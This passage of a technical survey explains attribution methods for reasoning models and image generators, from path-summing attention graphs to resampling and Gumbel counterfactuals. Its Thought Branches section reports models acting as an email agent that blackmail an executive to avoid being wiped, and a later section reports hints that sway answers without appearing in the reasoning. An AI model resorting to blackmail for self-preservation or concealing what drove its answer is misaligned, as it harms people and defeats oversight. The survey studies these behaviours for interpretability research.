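CAGE needs scores for every generated sentence, including those nobody asked about. At the level of tokens, a chain of thought with 5,000 tokens would require 5,000 separate attributions. Pan and colleagues avoid this with FlashTrace, which scores a whole span of text at once. In an attention head, the contribution of an earlier token j to a later token i is an attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ multiplied by a vector $v_j$. Since that vector doesn't depend on i, the contribution to a whole span S is

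$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

The software therefore adds up the weights, which are single numbers, and handles each long vector only once. The token's score is how much the span's combined vector would shrink without this contribution, or zero if the vector would grow.

FlashTrace works backwards in hops. The first hop scores the answer and divides the credit between the prompt and the reasoning. The next hop targets the reasoning, weighting each token by the credit it just received. In the two-path example, the first hop gives p1 a score of 0.1 and g1 a score of 0.6. The second passes 80% of g1's credit to p1, so p1's total is again 0.58. With a longer chain of reasoning, the results would differ from CAGE's, because FlashTrace makes only one extra hop by default, and any credit left on the reasoning after that hop never reaches the prompt.

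On a machine with five GPUs and 400 gigabytes of GPU memory in total, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds for a target of 5,000 tokens, while the fastest of the older methods took more than 38 minutes. Memory remains an obstacle for long texts because the space needed to store the attention weights grows with the square of the text's length, unless the software recomputes them when needed.

On 100 multi-step questions, FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds, compared with 11.2 for tracing every reasoning token separately, but its score on a deletion test was about 10% worse (0.128 versus 0.116, where lower is better). It did much better than older methods at finding chains of variable assignments hidden in irrelevant text, such as one variable set to a number and a second set equal to the first. With a four-step chain, it ranked 76% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth of the prompt's tokens, compared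 with 25% for the next-best method.

It is less clear that the hops themselves help. Pan and colleagues write that the extra hop significantly improves faithfulness, but their own deletion scores on the multi-step questions, where lower is better, are 0.127 with no extra hop, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three. The best older method scored 0.146, so FlashTrace's advantage on this task seems to come from scoring the answer as a span. The test may also be poor at detecting the effect of hops, because it tracks the probability of the reasoning and the answer together. A prompt token that affected only an irrelevant part of the reasoning would still count as important.

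FlowTracer, from Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, has a different purpose. It looks for the reasoning tokens that matter most to an answer, so that reinforcement learning can give them more weight. Its links are attention weights averaged over the middle layers. Many of these links lead to text that the answer never uses, so FlowTracer first works backwards to compute h, the amount of influence from each token that reaches the answer. It then rescales the link from token i to token k:

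$$W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\, h(k)}{h(i)}$$

Suppose a token has two outgoing links of 0.4, one to a token with an h of 0.5 and the other to a dead end with an h of 0. Its own h is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The rescaled links are 0.2 / 0.2 = 1 and 0, so all the flow avoids the dead end. CAGE scales the links coming into each sentence to sum to 1, while FlowTracer does this for the links going out of each token. FlowTracer then starts an equal amount of flow at every question token and measures how much passes through each later token.

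To test this, Dong and colleagues had a small Qwen3 model solve maths problems again while they blocked attention to a fifth of the tokens.

| Tokens blocked | Answer changed | Switched between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

The high-flow tokens were mostly punctuation, line breaks, mathematical operators and repeated variable names. Dong and colleagues interpret them as points where the model gathers information and passes it on. But some of these tokens may act as attention sinks, and blocking them could disrupt the model generally. Blocking random punctuation marks and operators would have been a better comparison than blocking random tokens of all kinds.

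FlowTracer requires one extra pass through the model. In training, this added about 1.6 seconds per step for responses of up to roughly 1,000 tokens, and 9 to 11 seconds for responses of up to 8,000. The extra time was 2% to 4.5% of the step's total. Dong and colleagues warn that attention graphs may become noisier with very long texts. The method also needs a clearly marked answer, such as a number in a box, so it doesn't yet suit essays or sequences of tool calls.

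### Reasoning about an image

A similar problem arises with models that reason about images, because they describe the image and then draw a conclusion largely from that description. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the decisive part of the image is an officer's cap. The patch showing the cap ranked 164th out of 176 by direct score, 51st when only the strongest path through the reasoning was followed, and 2nd when all the paths were added up. The cap had influenced the answer through several words, including "wearing" and "badge", so no single path carried much of the credit.

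VTRACE builds its table from attention weights and the vectors they carry. It subtracts the average over all image patches from each patch's vector, so that a patch's score reflects how it differs from the rest. It does the same for the words of the prompt. Its path sum is mathematically the same as CAGE's, but VTRACE divides the whole table by its largest entry instead of scaling each row. A token's credit can therefore exceed 1, so the scores can rank tokens but aren't shares of a whole.

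Ranking patches and words together takes one more step, because existing methods tend to give words much higher scores. VTRACE masks the image alone, the text alone, and then both, and records how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. If it falls by 3, 4 and 6, the Shapley value of the image is (3 + 6 − 4) / 2 = 2.5 and that of the text is (4 + 6 − 3) / 2 = 3.5. The image's share is 2.5 / 6, or about 42%, and VTRACE rescales the patch scores so that they add up to this share of the total.

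Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods, including FlashTrace and FlowTracer, on six sets of visual reasoning problems. When the methods ranked only image patches, VTRACE's insertion scores were on average 6.8% higher than the best competitor's, and its deletion scores were 9.3% lower. When they ranked patches and words together, its insertion scores were 7.1% higher and its deletion scores 18.0% lower. VTRACE took 0.26 seconds to explain a full response and needed 31 gigabytes of memory for a sequence of about 3,000 tokens.

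The path sum accounted for much of VTRACE's performance. Without it, the insertion score for patches and words together fell from 0.610 to 0.470, and the deletion score rose from 0.187 to 0.273. By comparison, FlashTrace's extra hop made almost no difference. The two studies used different models, tasks and link scores, so it's hard to tell why indirect paths mattered so much more for VTRACE.

### What the path sum assumes

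Multiplying shares along a path assumes that any text based on a sentence draws on that sentence's sources in the same proportions as the sentence did. Suppose the model writes "The museum opened in 1931 and entry costs nine euros", drawing 80% on the prompt sentence about the opening and 20% on the one about the price. It then calculates that three tickets cost 27 euros. Only the price matters here, but the path sum assigns 80% of the credit to the sentence about the opening. Using smaller units reduces the error, because "nine" and "1931" then have separate scores, but it makes the table much larger.

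Scaling each row to sum to 1 discards the strength of the influence, so raw scores of 0.02 and 0.01 become the same shares as 4 and 2. Even if the model knew a fact from training and would have written the sentence whatever the prompt contained, all of the sentence's credit still goes to the prompt. The 0.58 in the two-path example is therefore p1's share of the influence that CAGE traced, but p1 doesn't necessarily account for 58% of the answer's probability.

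Walker and Ewetz defend the scaling on practical grounds, since without it path sums in their examples could grow so large that one sentence outweighed all the others. With sentence replacement on Qwen 3 8B, scaling improved the deletion score from 0.212 to 0.186 (lower is better), compared with 0.241 for direct scoring. They conclude that removing the scaling consistently makes CAGE worse, but the unscaled version did slightly better with attention × Integrated Gradients (0.346 against 0.351).

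Setting negative scores to zero discards inhibition, the effect of text that makes a later sentence less likely. In the two-path example, p3 lowered the answer's log-probability by 2, more than p2 raised it, yet p3 receives no attribution. In the itinerary prompt that forbade commas, the effect of the word "commas" on a comma would also disappear. Two negative links can also combine into a positive influence. A prompt sentence may make a mistaken step less likely when that step would have led the model away from its answer, and CAGE doesn't count this influence because it drops both links. But if negative scores are kept, the signs flip from one link to the next and the sums become unstable.

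Some useful text in the reasoning has negative scores. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (Wang, Liu and Ren, 2026) applied Integrated Gradients to the probability of the correct answer. The opening segments often had negative totals, even though they typically set up the problem and began exploring it. Wang and colleagues therefore ranked segments by the size of their scores, ignoring signs, and found that 30% to 40% of the segments held 80% of the attribution. FlashTrace and VTRACE discard negative contributions, so they would miss some of this exploration.

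### The reasoning stays as written

Each of these graphs describes a single finished text. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) distinguish influence within such a text from influence on what the model might have written instead. Their method, AttriCoT, measures only influence within the text. It leaves out one sentence or step at a time, rescores all the later steps, and fits a linear model to the changes in their scores. Unlike CAGE, AttriCoT keeps negative weights, but it reports only direct influence and doesn't add up influence along paths.

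In AttriCoT's results for four models, the prompt's direct influence was high at the start of the reasoning, fell over roughly the first fifth to two fifths of the output, and generally rose again to a peak between the middle and the last fifth. Wei and colleagues suggest that the later rise came from the models checking a proposed answer against the question, but they haven't yet tested this explanation.

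As with repeated facts in a prompt, removing an early step hardly affects the answer if a later step restates it. Wang and colleagues make this objection to removal methods and argue that Integrated Gradients also captures indirect influence. It captures influence that passes through the network's internal states at later tokens, but the tokens stay the same, so it can't show that a different early step would have led to a different later one.

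The path sum has the same limit. In the two-path example, if the user had left out p1, the model might never have written g1. It might have reached the same answer by another route, reached a different answer, or asked for more information. The score of 0.58 doesn't predict which of these would happen. VTRACE's insertion and deletion tests can't show this either, because they only rescore the original response. FlowTracer's blocking test let the model write again, but chance alone can change an answer. Measuring the effect of leaving out p1 therefore requires many new responses both with and without it.

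## Allowing for chance by generating again

Rescoring shows how probable a finished output would be under a changed prompt, but not what the model would have written instead, which Nguyen treats as a separate question. In the museum example, "In 1931" becomes very improbable without the sentence about the opening. The model might then write "In 1987", a statement that the text gives no date, or a request for more information. The low probability doesn't show which, so the analyst has to delete the sentence and have the model generate a new answer.

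Gradients can't show what the model would have written either, because they do not pass through a sampled token. A small change in the prompt's embeddings changes the next-token probabilities smoothly, but for a given random number, the software picks either the same token as before or a different one. The derivative of that choice is zero except at the points where the token switches, where it doesn't exist.

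One early random choice can change everything generated after it. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a story that starts "Billy woke up in a", where sampling "hotel" or "spaceship" as the next word leads to very different plots.

### Counting outcomes

Resampling takes the draws into account by running the model many times with a part of the text and many times without it, then comparing how often each outcome occurs. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares of continuations that reach an outcome with and without the part, and each set has n continuations, the effect and its standard error are

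$$E = p_1 - p_0, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

Suppose 60 of 100 continuations reach answer A with a sentence kept and 20 of 100 reach it without the sentence. The effect is 0.40 with a standard error of about 0.06, so the true effect probably lies between 0.28 and 0.52. With 10 continuations in each set and the same proportions, the standard error is about 0.20, and the true effect could be anything from almost zero to 0.8. Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations. Measuring an effect of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.02 takes about 1,250 continuations in each set if the outcome occurs about half the time.

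If the sentence is in the prompt, the analyst deletes it. If the model wrote it as part of its reasoning, the analyst ends the text just before it and lets the model continue. The model may then write the same sentence again, or one very close to it, and that continuation shows little about what happens without the sentence.

### Sentences that come back

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, dealt with this by counting only the continuations in which the model wrote something different. Their importance score for sentence $S_i$ is

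$$\mathrm{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \big\|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

Here A is the outcome when the sentence stays, A′ is the outcome after resampling, and $T_i$ is the sentence the model writes in its place. The sign ≉ means the two sentences differ in meaning. A separate model judges this by comparing their embeddings. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of outcomes.

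They tested the score on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and 10 maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, using one right and one wrong solution to each. Calculations mattered most under an older method, which interrupts the reasoning after each sentence and forces an immediate answer. When the model could finish its reasoning, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more. This is probably because a plan determines which calculations follow. A calculation changes the forced answer, but the model would usually have performed it anyway.

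Bogdan and colleagues also blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured the change in each later sentence of the fixed text. These direct effects correlated at only 0.20 with the effects from resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some of the disagreement is sampling noise, but resampling also measures indirect influence through newly written text, which even path-summing methods leave out.

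In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to a case where a model's stated motives seem to explain its behaviour. In the prompt, the model is a company's email agent, and the emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the agent that afternoon. For each of four reasoning models, Macar and colleagues collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Another language model sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

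With the original formula, all types of sentence looked about equally important. One reason is that an idea removed at one point often reappears later. Macar and colleagues therefore measured resilience, the number of removals an idea survives:

1. Resample from the position of the sentence.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest to it in meaning.
3. If the two are similar enough, resample from the position of the new sentence, and repeat.
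4. Stop when no similar sentence appears, and count the rounds.

They then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never came back. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. For comparison, a change in the blackmail rate from 50% to 53% gives a divergence of about 0.002. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect.

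The figure for plans may be too high, because the revised measure selects continuations by what happens later in them. A continuation that ends without blackmail is unlikely to contain a plan for it, so the continuations with no plan will mostly end without blackmail, even if removing the one sentence made little difference. Such selection would be more likely to inflate the figure for self-preservation than to shrink it, so the near-zero result is more convincing. Macar and colleagues don't claim that it rules out self-preservation inside the network, since they measured only the effect of the written statements in one scenario.

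Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, object to counting only continuations that differ in meaning, because when a model almost always writes a similar sentence, few different ones remain and the estimate becomes unreliable. They use a reasoning step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. This is the probability of reaching the original answer just after the step minus the probability just before it, which includes the cases where the model would write the same step again. A step that works out part of a logical expression may be necessary for the right answer, but its advantage is zero if the model would reliably reach that answer from any point. Advantage measures what a step changed compared with the model's usual behaviour, while Macar and colleagues try to measure what would happen if the step's content were missing.

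### Inserting text instead of removing it

Writing a sentence by hand and inserting it into the reasoning to see what happens takes less computation. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or a wish to pause. These sentences had little effect on the blackmail rate, whether they were hand-written, came from other models or came from the same model in other contexts. Sentences that the model generated at that point, selected for expressing the same kind of thought, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

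The immediate reactions differed less. In the blackmail scenario, the model's plan changed right after 64.7% of the hand-written insertions and 67.4% of the resampled ones. The reasoning continued as if nothing had been inserted after 24.5% and 11.4%, respectively. Since the hand-written sentences changed the plan nearly as often but had little effect on the outcome, the model probably reversed many of those changes later. The resampled sentences may also have fitted the situation more closely, which would explain part of their larger effect on the outcome.

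von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, provide a check on a larger scale. They took correct reasoning from nine open models and altered it in seven ways, including a false mathematical fact, a random paragraph from Wikipedia and the start of reasoning about another topic. They made each change at five points in the text and generated eight continuations every time. In most cases, at least five of the eight still reached the right answer. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least well.

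The continuations often began with "Wait" and then corrected or dismissed the inserted text. An unchanged answer after an insertion is therefore weak evidence that the sentence's content doesn't matter, which supports using text the model would plausibly write. Recovery also took extra computation, with random Wikipedia text making the reasoning more than 200% longer on average. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, so recovery may be less common on harder ones.

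In their experiments, rewording all the reasoning up to a given point, without changing its meaning, lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. It also cut the share of later sentences expressing doubt from 15.3% to 7.6%. A resampling method that treats sentences with similar meanings as the same would miss effects of wording like these.

### A hint the reasoning never mentions

Macar and colleagues also studied information that affects an answer without appearing in the reasoning. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint suggesting a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They kept 40 questions for which the hint raised the rate of that answer by more than 10 percentage points over 100 runs. For each, they picked one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

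They then copied the opening sentences of that chain into a prompt without the hint and generated 100 continuations, repeating this with one more sentence each time. Any remaining preference for the hinted answer had to come from those sentences. The share of continuations giving the hinted answer usually rose gradually and rarely jumped at a single sentence. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint nudged many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. Across the full set of chains, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often with a hint.

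The gradual rise alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because every selected chain ended in the hinted answer. The rate therefore had to approach 100% as less of the chain remained to be rewritten. Du and colleagues found the same pattern in maths problems without hints, where a small reasoning model approached its wrong answers gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%. Comparing the hinted chains with unhinted ones that reached the same wrong answer would show how much of the pattern is due to the hint. The drop in "Wait" doesn't have this problem, because it was measured by comparing chains with and without a hint.

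Leaving the hint in the prompt can give a very different result. Du and colleagues asked a small model for moral verdicts on 100 everyday conflicts, with or without a cue favouring one verdict. Without the cue, 58% of responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the final verdict. With it, only 15% did, and the model gave the suggested verdict 95% of the time. In one example, the verdict was nearly certain before the reasoning started, so no step could raise its probability much. Resampling from points within that reasoning would identify no important step, even though the cue had a large effect.

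### Tokens where outputs fork

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues looked for single tokens that change the outcome. They had GPT-3.5 answer a question by always taking the most probable token. At each position, they tried every alternative with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations from each. They weighted the answers by the probabilities of the tokens that led to them, then used a statistical model to find positions where the answers changed abruptly.

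One question required the model to identify an American actress. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia". From then on, nearly all continuations ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara. That answer had a probability of only about 40% at the start, although the final tokens suggested that the model was almost certain. Some forks were at less obvious tokens, as in a maths problem where the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by".

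The study covered seven tasks with about 30 examples each. The share of examples with at least one abrupt change ranged from 63% for joining the last letters of names to 0% for tracking coin flips. The share was 7% for writing a short story with one of two given endings.

Analysing one output took about a million generated tokens, and longer reasoning requires far more. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Generating 100 continuations from every sentence would take about 30 million tokens per trace if the average continuation were half as long as the trace. By contrast, rescoring takes only one pass through the model for each change.

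Using fewer continuations saves money but creates false forks. With 30 continuations, an outcome that occurs half the time has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so its measured rate varies even if the true rate hasn't changed. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) generated up to 1,000 continuations per token for two questions. Most of the fluctuations disappeared, leaving smooth stretches separated by a few sharp changes. The noise shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of continuations, as expected for independent draws.

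They used this pattern to reduce the number of continuations needed. Their method finds the sharp changes and averages neighbouring results between them. With 30 continuations at every token, it was about as accurate as using seven times as many without averaging, but at the largest forks it was slightly worse than the raw data. They tested it only on multiple-choice questions and two 8-billion-parameter models.

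Testing each step of a long chain of reasoning also produces false alarms. If an analyst tests 300 steps separately, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, about 15 will look important by chance. Du and colleagues avoided this by looking for lasting changes across the whole series of steps. On maths problems, they found that only about 2% of a small model's steps clearly changed the chance of reaching its final answer.

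The important steps were hard to spot by reading. In one geometry solution, the sentence "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup" had no effect, but a later sentence suggesting an error in the coordinates of point A raised the probability of the final answer from 52% to 94%. Language models did poorly when asked to pick them out, and even the best scored only about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the labels.

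### Deciding what counts as the same outcome

All these results depend on how the analyst groups outcomes. Maths answers and dates are easy to classify, but essays have no natural categories. If the analyst sorts the email agent's outputs only into blackmail and no blackmail, a change from veiled to explicit threats might not show up, but it does with the six categories that Macar and colleagues used.

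The result also depends on how change is measured. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 27, and a sentence shifts probability from one wrong answer, 28, to another, 30. The Kullback–Leibler divergence may be large even though the chance of a correct answer is unchanged. Du and colleagues criticise the importance formula for this reason, and because the divergence doesn't show whether a step moved the model towards an answer or away from it.

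### Keeping the random numbers fixed

Resampling explains a tendency better than it explains the single output a user has. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 continuations reached A with a sentence and 20 of 100 without it. If the sentence never prevented A, then 20 of the 60 would have reached A anyway, and the chance that the sentence made the difference to a user's output among those 60 is two thirds. But if the sentence would have prevented A in all 20 of the continuations that reached it without the sentence, then the sentence made the difference in all 60. Both cases produce the same counts, so we can't tell from the counts which is true.

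A more specific answer requires changing the sentence while keeping the random draws the same, just as users of image generators can change a prompt but keep the seed. To do this, we need to separate the draws from the model's calculation. One method, the Gumbel-max construction, adds a random bonus to each candidate token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. Each bonus is −ln(−ln u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, this method picks each token with exactly its usual probability.

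| Token | Logit | Bonus | Total | New logit | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

In this invented example, the software picks B, which has a probability of only 0.24, because B received a large bonus. If a change to the prompt raises A's logit to 2.5 and the bonuses stay the same, the software picks A, but if A's logit rises only to 2.2, it still picks B. In general, when the bonuses stay the same, a different token can replace the original only if it has become more probable relative to the original. This is called counterfactual stability.

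In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) record the state of the random number generator at each token so that they can reuse the same random numbers later. Reusing the original seed isn't enough if the new run starts partway through the text, because the random numbers then line up with the wrong tokens. In one test, they had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence, and generated the rest again. The story diverged after a few words when they used new random numbers. With the original ones, it stayed the same for longer but then gained a lost lover and a happy ending, so the name change itself affected the plot.

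In another test, the researchers had a model invent census records, then changed each person's sex and had the model generate the record again with the same random numbers. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when the model rewrote the men as women, and most women's incomes stayed the same or rose when it rewrote the women as men. Comparing medians alone would have missed this, because men and women had the same median income in the original records.

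Usually nobody has recorded the random numbers behind a text. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, show how to draw bonuses that fit a finished text, meaning the chosen token has the highest total at every position. Many sets of bonuses fit, so the method gives a range of possible alternative texts rather than one. They used it to study changes to a model rather than its prompt. They edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome and regenerated 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. Only 54.6% of the new versions mentioned Rome, and unrelated details often changed.

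The Gumbel construction is also only one of many ways to draw a token. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A simpler sampler draws one number between 0 and 1 and picks A below 0.4, B from there to 0.7, and C above that. A draw of 0.65 gives B. If a new prompt changes the probabilities to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, B now covers the range from 0.1 to 0.6, so the same draw gives C, although B has become more probable. The Gumbel construction would have kept B. For any given prompt, a token is equally likely under either sampler, so resampling cannot show whether the new prompt would have given B or C. Deciding between them requires knowing, or assuming, how the software drew the original token.

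Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that keeping the same token can also be the wrong goal. In their example, a model playing a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In another scene, it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Fixed bonuses make "2" more likely again, even though it now means the opposite. Pona and colleagues instead label each action by its meaning, such as cautious or courageous, and carry the label over to the new scene. This works even for models that return only text. However, someone has to choose the labels, and the method predicts the kind of action the model would have taken, not its exact words.

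## Explaining image and video generators

Someone who asks a text-to-image model for "monkey with hat walking" may want to know which word shaped a given region of the picture, or which denoising steps determined the monkey's position or the colour of its hat. In the terms used earlier, the eligible features are the prompt words in the first case and the denoising steps in the second. The target score is harder to choose than for text, because a diffusion model doesn't give a probability for the finished hat.

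### One map for each word

The widely used method DAAM needs no target score, because it uses attention weights recorded while the model makes the image. Tang, Liu and colleagues developed it for Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open model, in *What the DAAM* (2022). The model's denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks its representation of the image through a series of layers and then enlarges it again. Cross-attention layers in the U-Net bring in the prompt. In each of these layers, each image location has a weight for every prompt word, and the weights at a location sum to 1. A word's weights across all locations form its cross-attention map.

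DAAM combines these maps in four steps:

1. Record the word's map in every layer, attention head and denoising step.
2. Enlarge all the maps to the size of the image, since the deeper layers have coarser maps.
3. Add them up.
4. To get a yes-or-no mask, keep the locations whose total is at least a set fraction of the highest total.

For word k, the total at location (x, y) is

$$D_k(x,y) = \sum_{t,l,h} F_{t,l,h,k}(x,y)$$

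where F is the enlarged map for denoising step t, layer l and head h. If the highest total is 50 and the fraction is 0.4, the mask keeps every location that scores 20 or more.

Tang and colleagues compared DAAM's masks with outlines that two annotators drew by hand around objects in 200 generated images. Half the images came from ordinary captions and half from captions with the nouns swapped around. They scored each match by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two shapes share divided by the total area they cover. If a mask covers 100 pixels, the object covers 80 and they share 60, the IoU is 60 / 120 = 50%. For 80 common types of object in the ordinary images, DAAM averaged 64.8%. Marking the whole image scored 20.4%, and the best segmentation model, which had learned from outlines of those same types, scored 84.0%. On the swapped captions, DAAM scored 60.8%.

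A word like "running" doesn't name an object with an outline, so Tang and colleagues asked people to rate how well the maps reflected 2,800 words. Nouns, verbs and adjectives averaged about "good", while numerals and adverbs were closer to "fair". Both tests measure plausibility, because they compare the maps with what people expect to see. They do not test whether the hat would disappear from the image if the user left "hat" out of the prompt.

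### How words share space

DAAM also shows how the maps of related words overlap. Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 images from captions and compared the maps of grammatically related words. A verb's map tended to contain its object's map. On average, 76% of the object's map lay inside the verb's, but only 46% of the verb's map lay inside the object's. Adjectives' maps typically spread well beyond the nouns they described, which is surprising because one might expect a word like "rusty" to cover only part of a shovel.

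When the attribution maps for two nouns in a prompt overlapped heavily, the image often failed to show both objects. Tang and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of the form "a giraffe and a zebra", about half of which named two things of the same kind. Both objects appeared in 52% of the images for similar pairs and 61% for dissimilar ones. The average overlap between the two maps, measured as intersection over union (IoU), was 46.7% for similar pairs and 22.9% for dissimilar ones. Both objects appeared more than 70% of the time when the overlap was low, and at most 36% of the time when it was high.

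This doesn't establish that the overlap caused the failures. If the model draws only a giraffe, the map for "zebra" may fall on the giraffe because the image contains no zebra. An analyst could test the direction of the effect by forcing the maps apart during generation and counting how often both animals appear.

### What the sum hides

Adding up the maps from all the heads combines heads that follow the object with heads that don't. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) averaged the maps from only the 30 heads most relevant to animals, out of the 128 cross-attention heads in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They chose these heads by running the model many times and counting how often each head responded more to words for animals than to words for 33 other concepts.

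On 100 pictures of animals, this gave an IoU of 0.777, against 0.754 for DAAM and 0.617 for the 30 least relevant heads. The gain over DAAM is small and depends on the number of heads. Park and colleagues chose 30 because it scored best on the same benchmark. With 20 heads, the best score was 0.744, below DAAM's.

Selecting attention heads was more useful for an ambiguous word. Given the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", the model drew both a live mouse and a computer mouse, and DAAM's map for "mouse" covered both. The heads most relevant to animals highlighted only the live mouse, while the heads most relevant to electronics highlighted only the computer mouse. This is a single example, but it suggests that different heads handled the two meanings.

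Adding up the denoising steps hides when things happened. Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, present a tool that displays DAAM maps for each of 30 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5. It summarises how spread out a word's map is by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the word's attention at location i. The entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39, when attention is spread evenly over four locations, and 0 when it is all on one. A map can move without changing its entropy, so the tool also measures how much the map changes from one step to the next.

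Xiao and Legrady used 60 prompts with the same 16 seeds for each. Attention was broad and moved a lot in the early steps, then changed little in the late steps. The tool can also compare two words at a given step. One view shows the smaller of the two words' weights at each location, which marks where their attention overlaps, and another subtracts one word's map from the other's. For "a red apple on a wooden table", the late maps put "apple" on the fruit and "table" across the surface below it.

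The tool divides generation into four named phases, which Xiao and Legrady describe as a convention for reading the display. They don't claim that other models share these phases. Eight people tried the tool in a pilot study and mostly found it useful. Xiao and Legrady warn that users may take the maps as proof of cause. A map that stops moving at step 12 suggests that the layout had settled by then, but confirming this requires changing something after step 12.

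### Words that are not in the prompt

A bias audit may need an attention map for "gender" in an image whose prompt mentions only a nurse. A method called OVAM can produce one, as Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues (2025) explain in *BIASMAP*. OVAM saves the vectors that represent each image location during generation. It then encodes a second prompt containing the new word and computes what the attention between that word and each location would have been. The second prompt isn't used in denoising, so the image doesn't change.

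A map for a word that the model never received shows which regions of the image match that word, according to the model's attention layers. It isn't an attribution in the usual sense, because the word can't have influenced the image.

Chakraborty and colleagues use OVAM to measure how much Stable Diffusion 1.5's maps for gender and race words overlap with its maps for profession words. They generated 100 face photos for each of 20 professions, kept the highest-scoring part of each map and computed the intersection over union (IoU). The average IoU with profession was 0.363 for gender and 0.414 for race. They interpret this overlap as hidden bias, but at least some of it may arise simply because the prompts ask for a photo of a face and the face fills much of the picture. Even two random masks that each covered 30% of an image would have an IoU of about 0.18.

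The experiments on reducing bias show that overlap and output can change separately. The gender gap below is the difference between the shares of images classified as male and female.

| Method | Gender gap in the images | Overlap of gender and profession |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.59 | 0.363 |
| FairDiffusion, which changes the prompts | 0.14 | 0.393 |
| BiasMap, which pushes the maps apart | 0.48 | 0.215 |

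Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a model can produce balanced outputs and still be biased internally. The figures also support the more sceptical reading that the overlap wasn't the main reason for the gender gap. BiasMap cut the overlap by 41% but removed less than a fifth of the gap.

### Diffusion transformers

Newer image models such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 have replaced the U-Net with a transformer that processes image patches and prompt tokens together. A U-Net keeps the prompt's vectors the same from layer to layer, so OVAM can add a word after the image is generated. These transformers update the prompt's vectors along with the image at each layer, and adding a word to the prompt would change the picture.

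Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, solve this by running extra words, which they call concepts, alongside the prompt. Each concept passes through the same layers as the prompt tokens. It takes in information from the image patches and the other concepts, but the patches and the prompt ignore it, so the image doesn't change. The map for each layer is

$$\phi = \mathrm{softmax}(o_x\, o_c^{\mathsf{T}})$$

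where $o_x$ and $o_c$ are the vectors that the attention operation outputs for the patches and the concepts. The softmax makes each patch's scores sum to 1 over the concepts. These output vectors include the value vectors, which attention weights leave out.

Helbling and colleagues tested how well the maps outline objects. The table gives the average IoU in percent on two standard image collections. SDXL is a U-Net model.

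| Method and model | ImageNet-Segmentation | Pascal VOC, one class | Pascal VOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention, Flux | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
| Raw cross-attention, Flux | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| DAAM, SDXL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |

The comparison with raw cross-attention is the more informative one because both methods used the same model. But Helbling and colleagues tested them on real photographs, adding noise to each and passing it through Flux, with the best results at a medium noise level. The test therefore shows that Flux can locate a dog in a photo it didn't make, which is weaker evidence about how it generates one.

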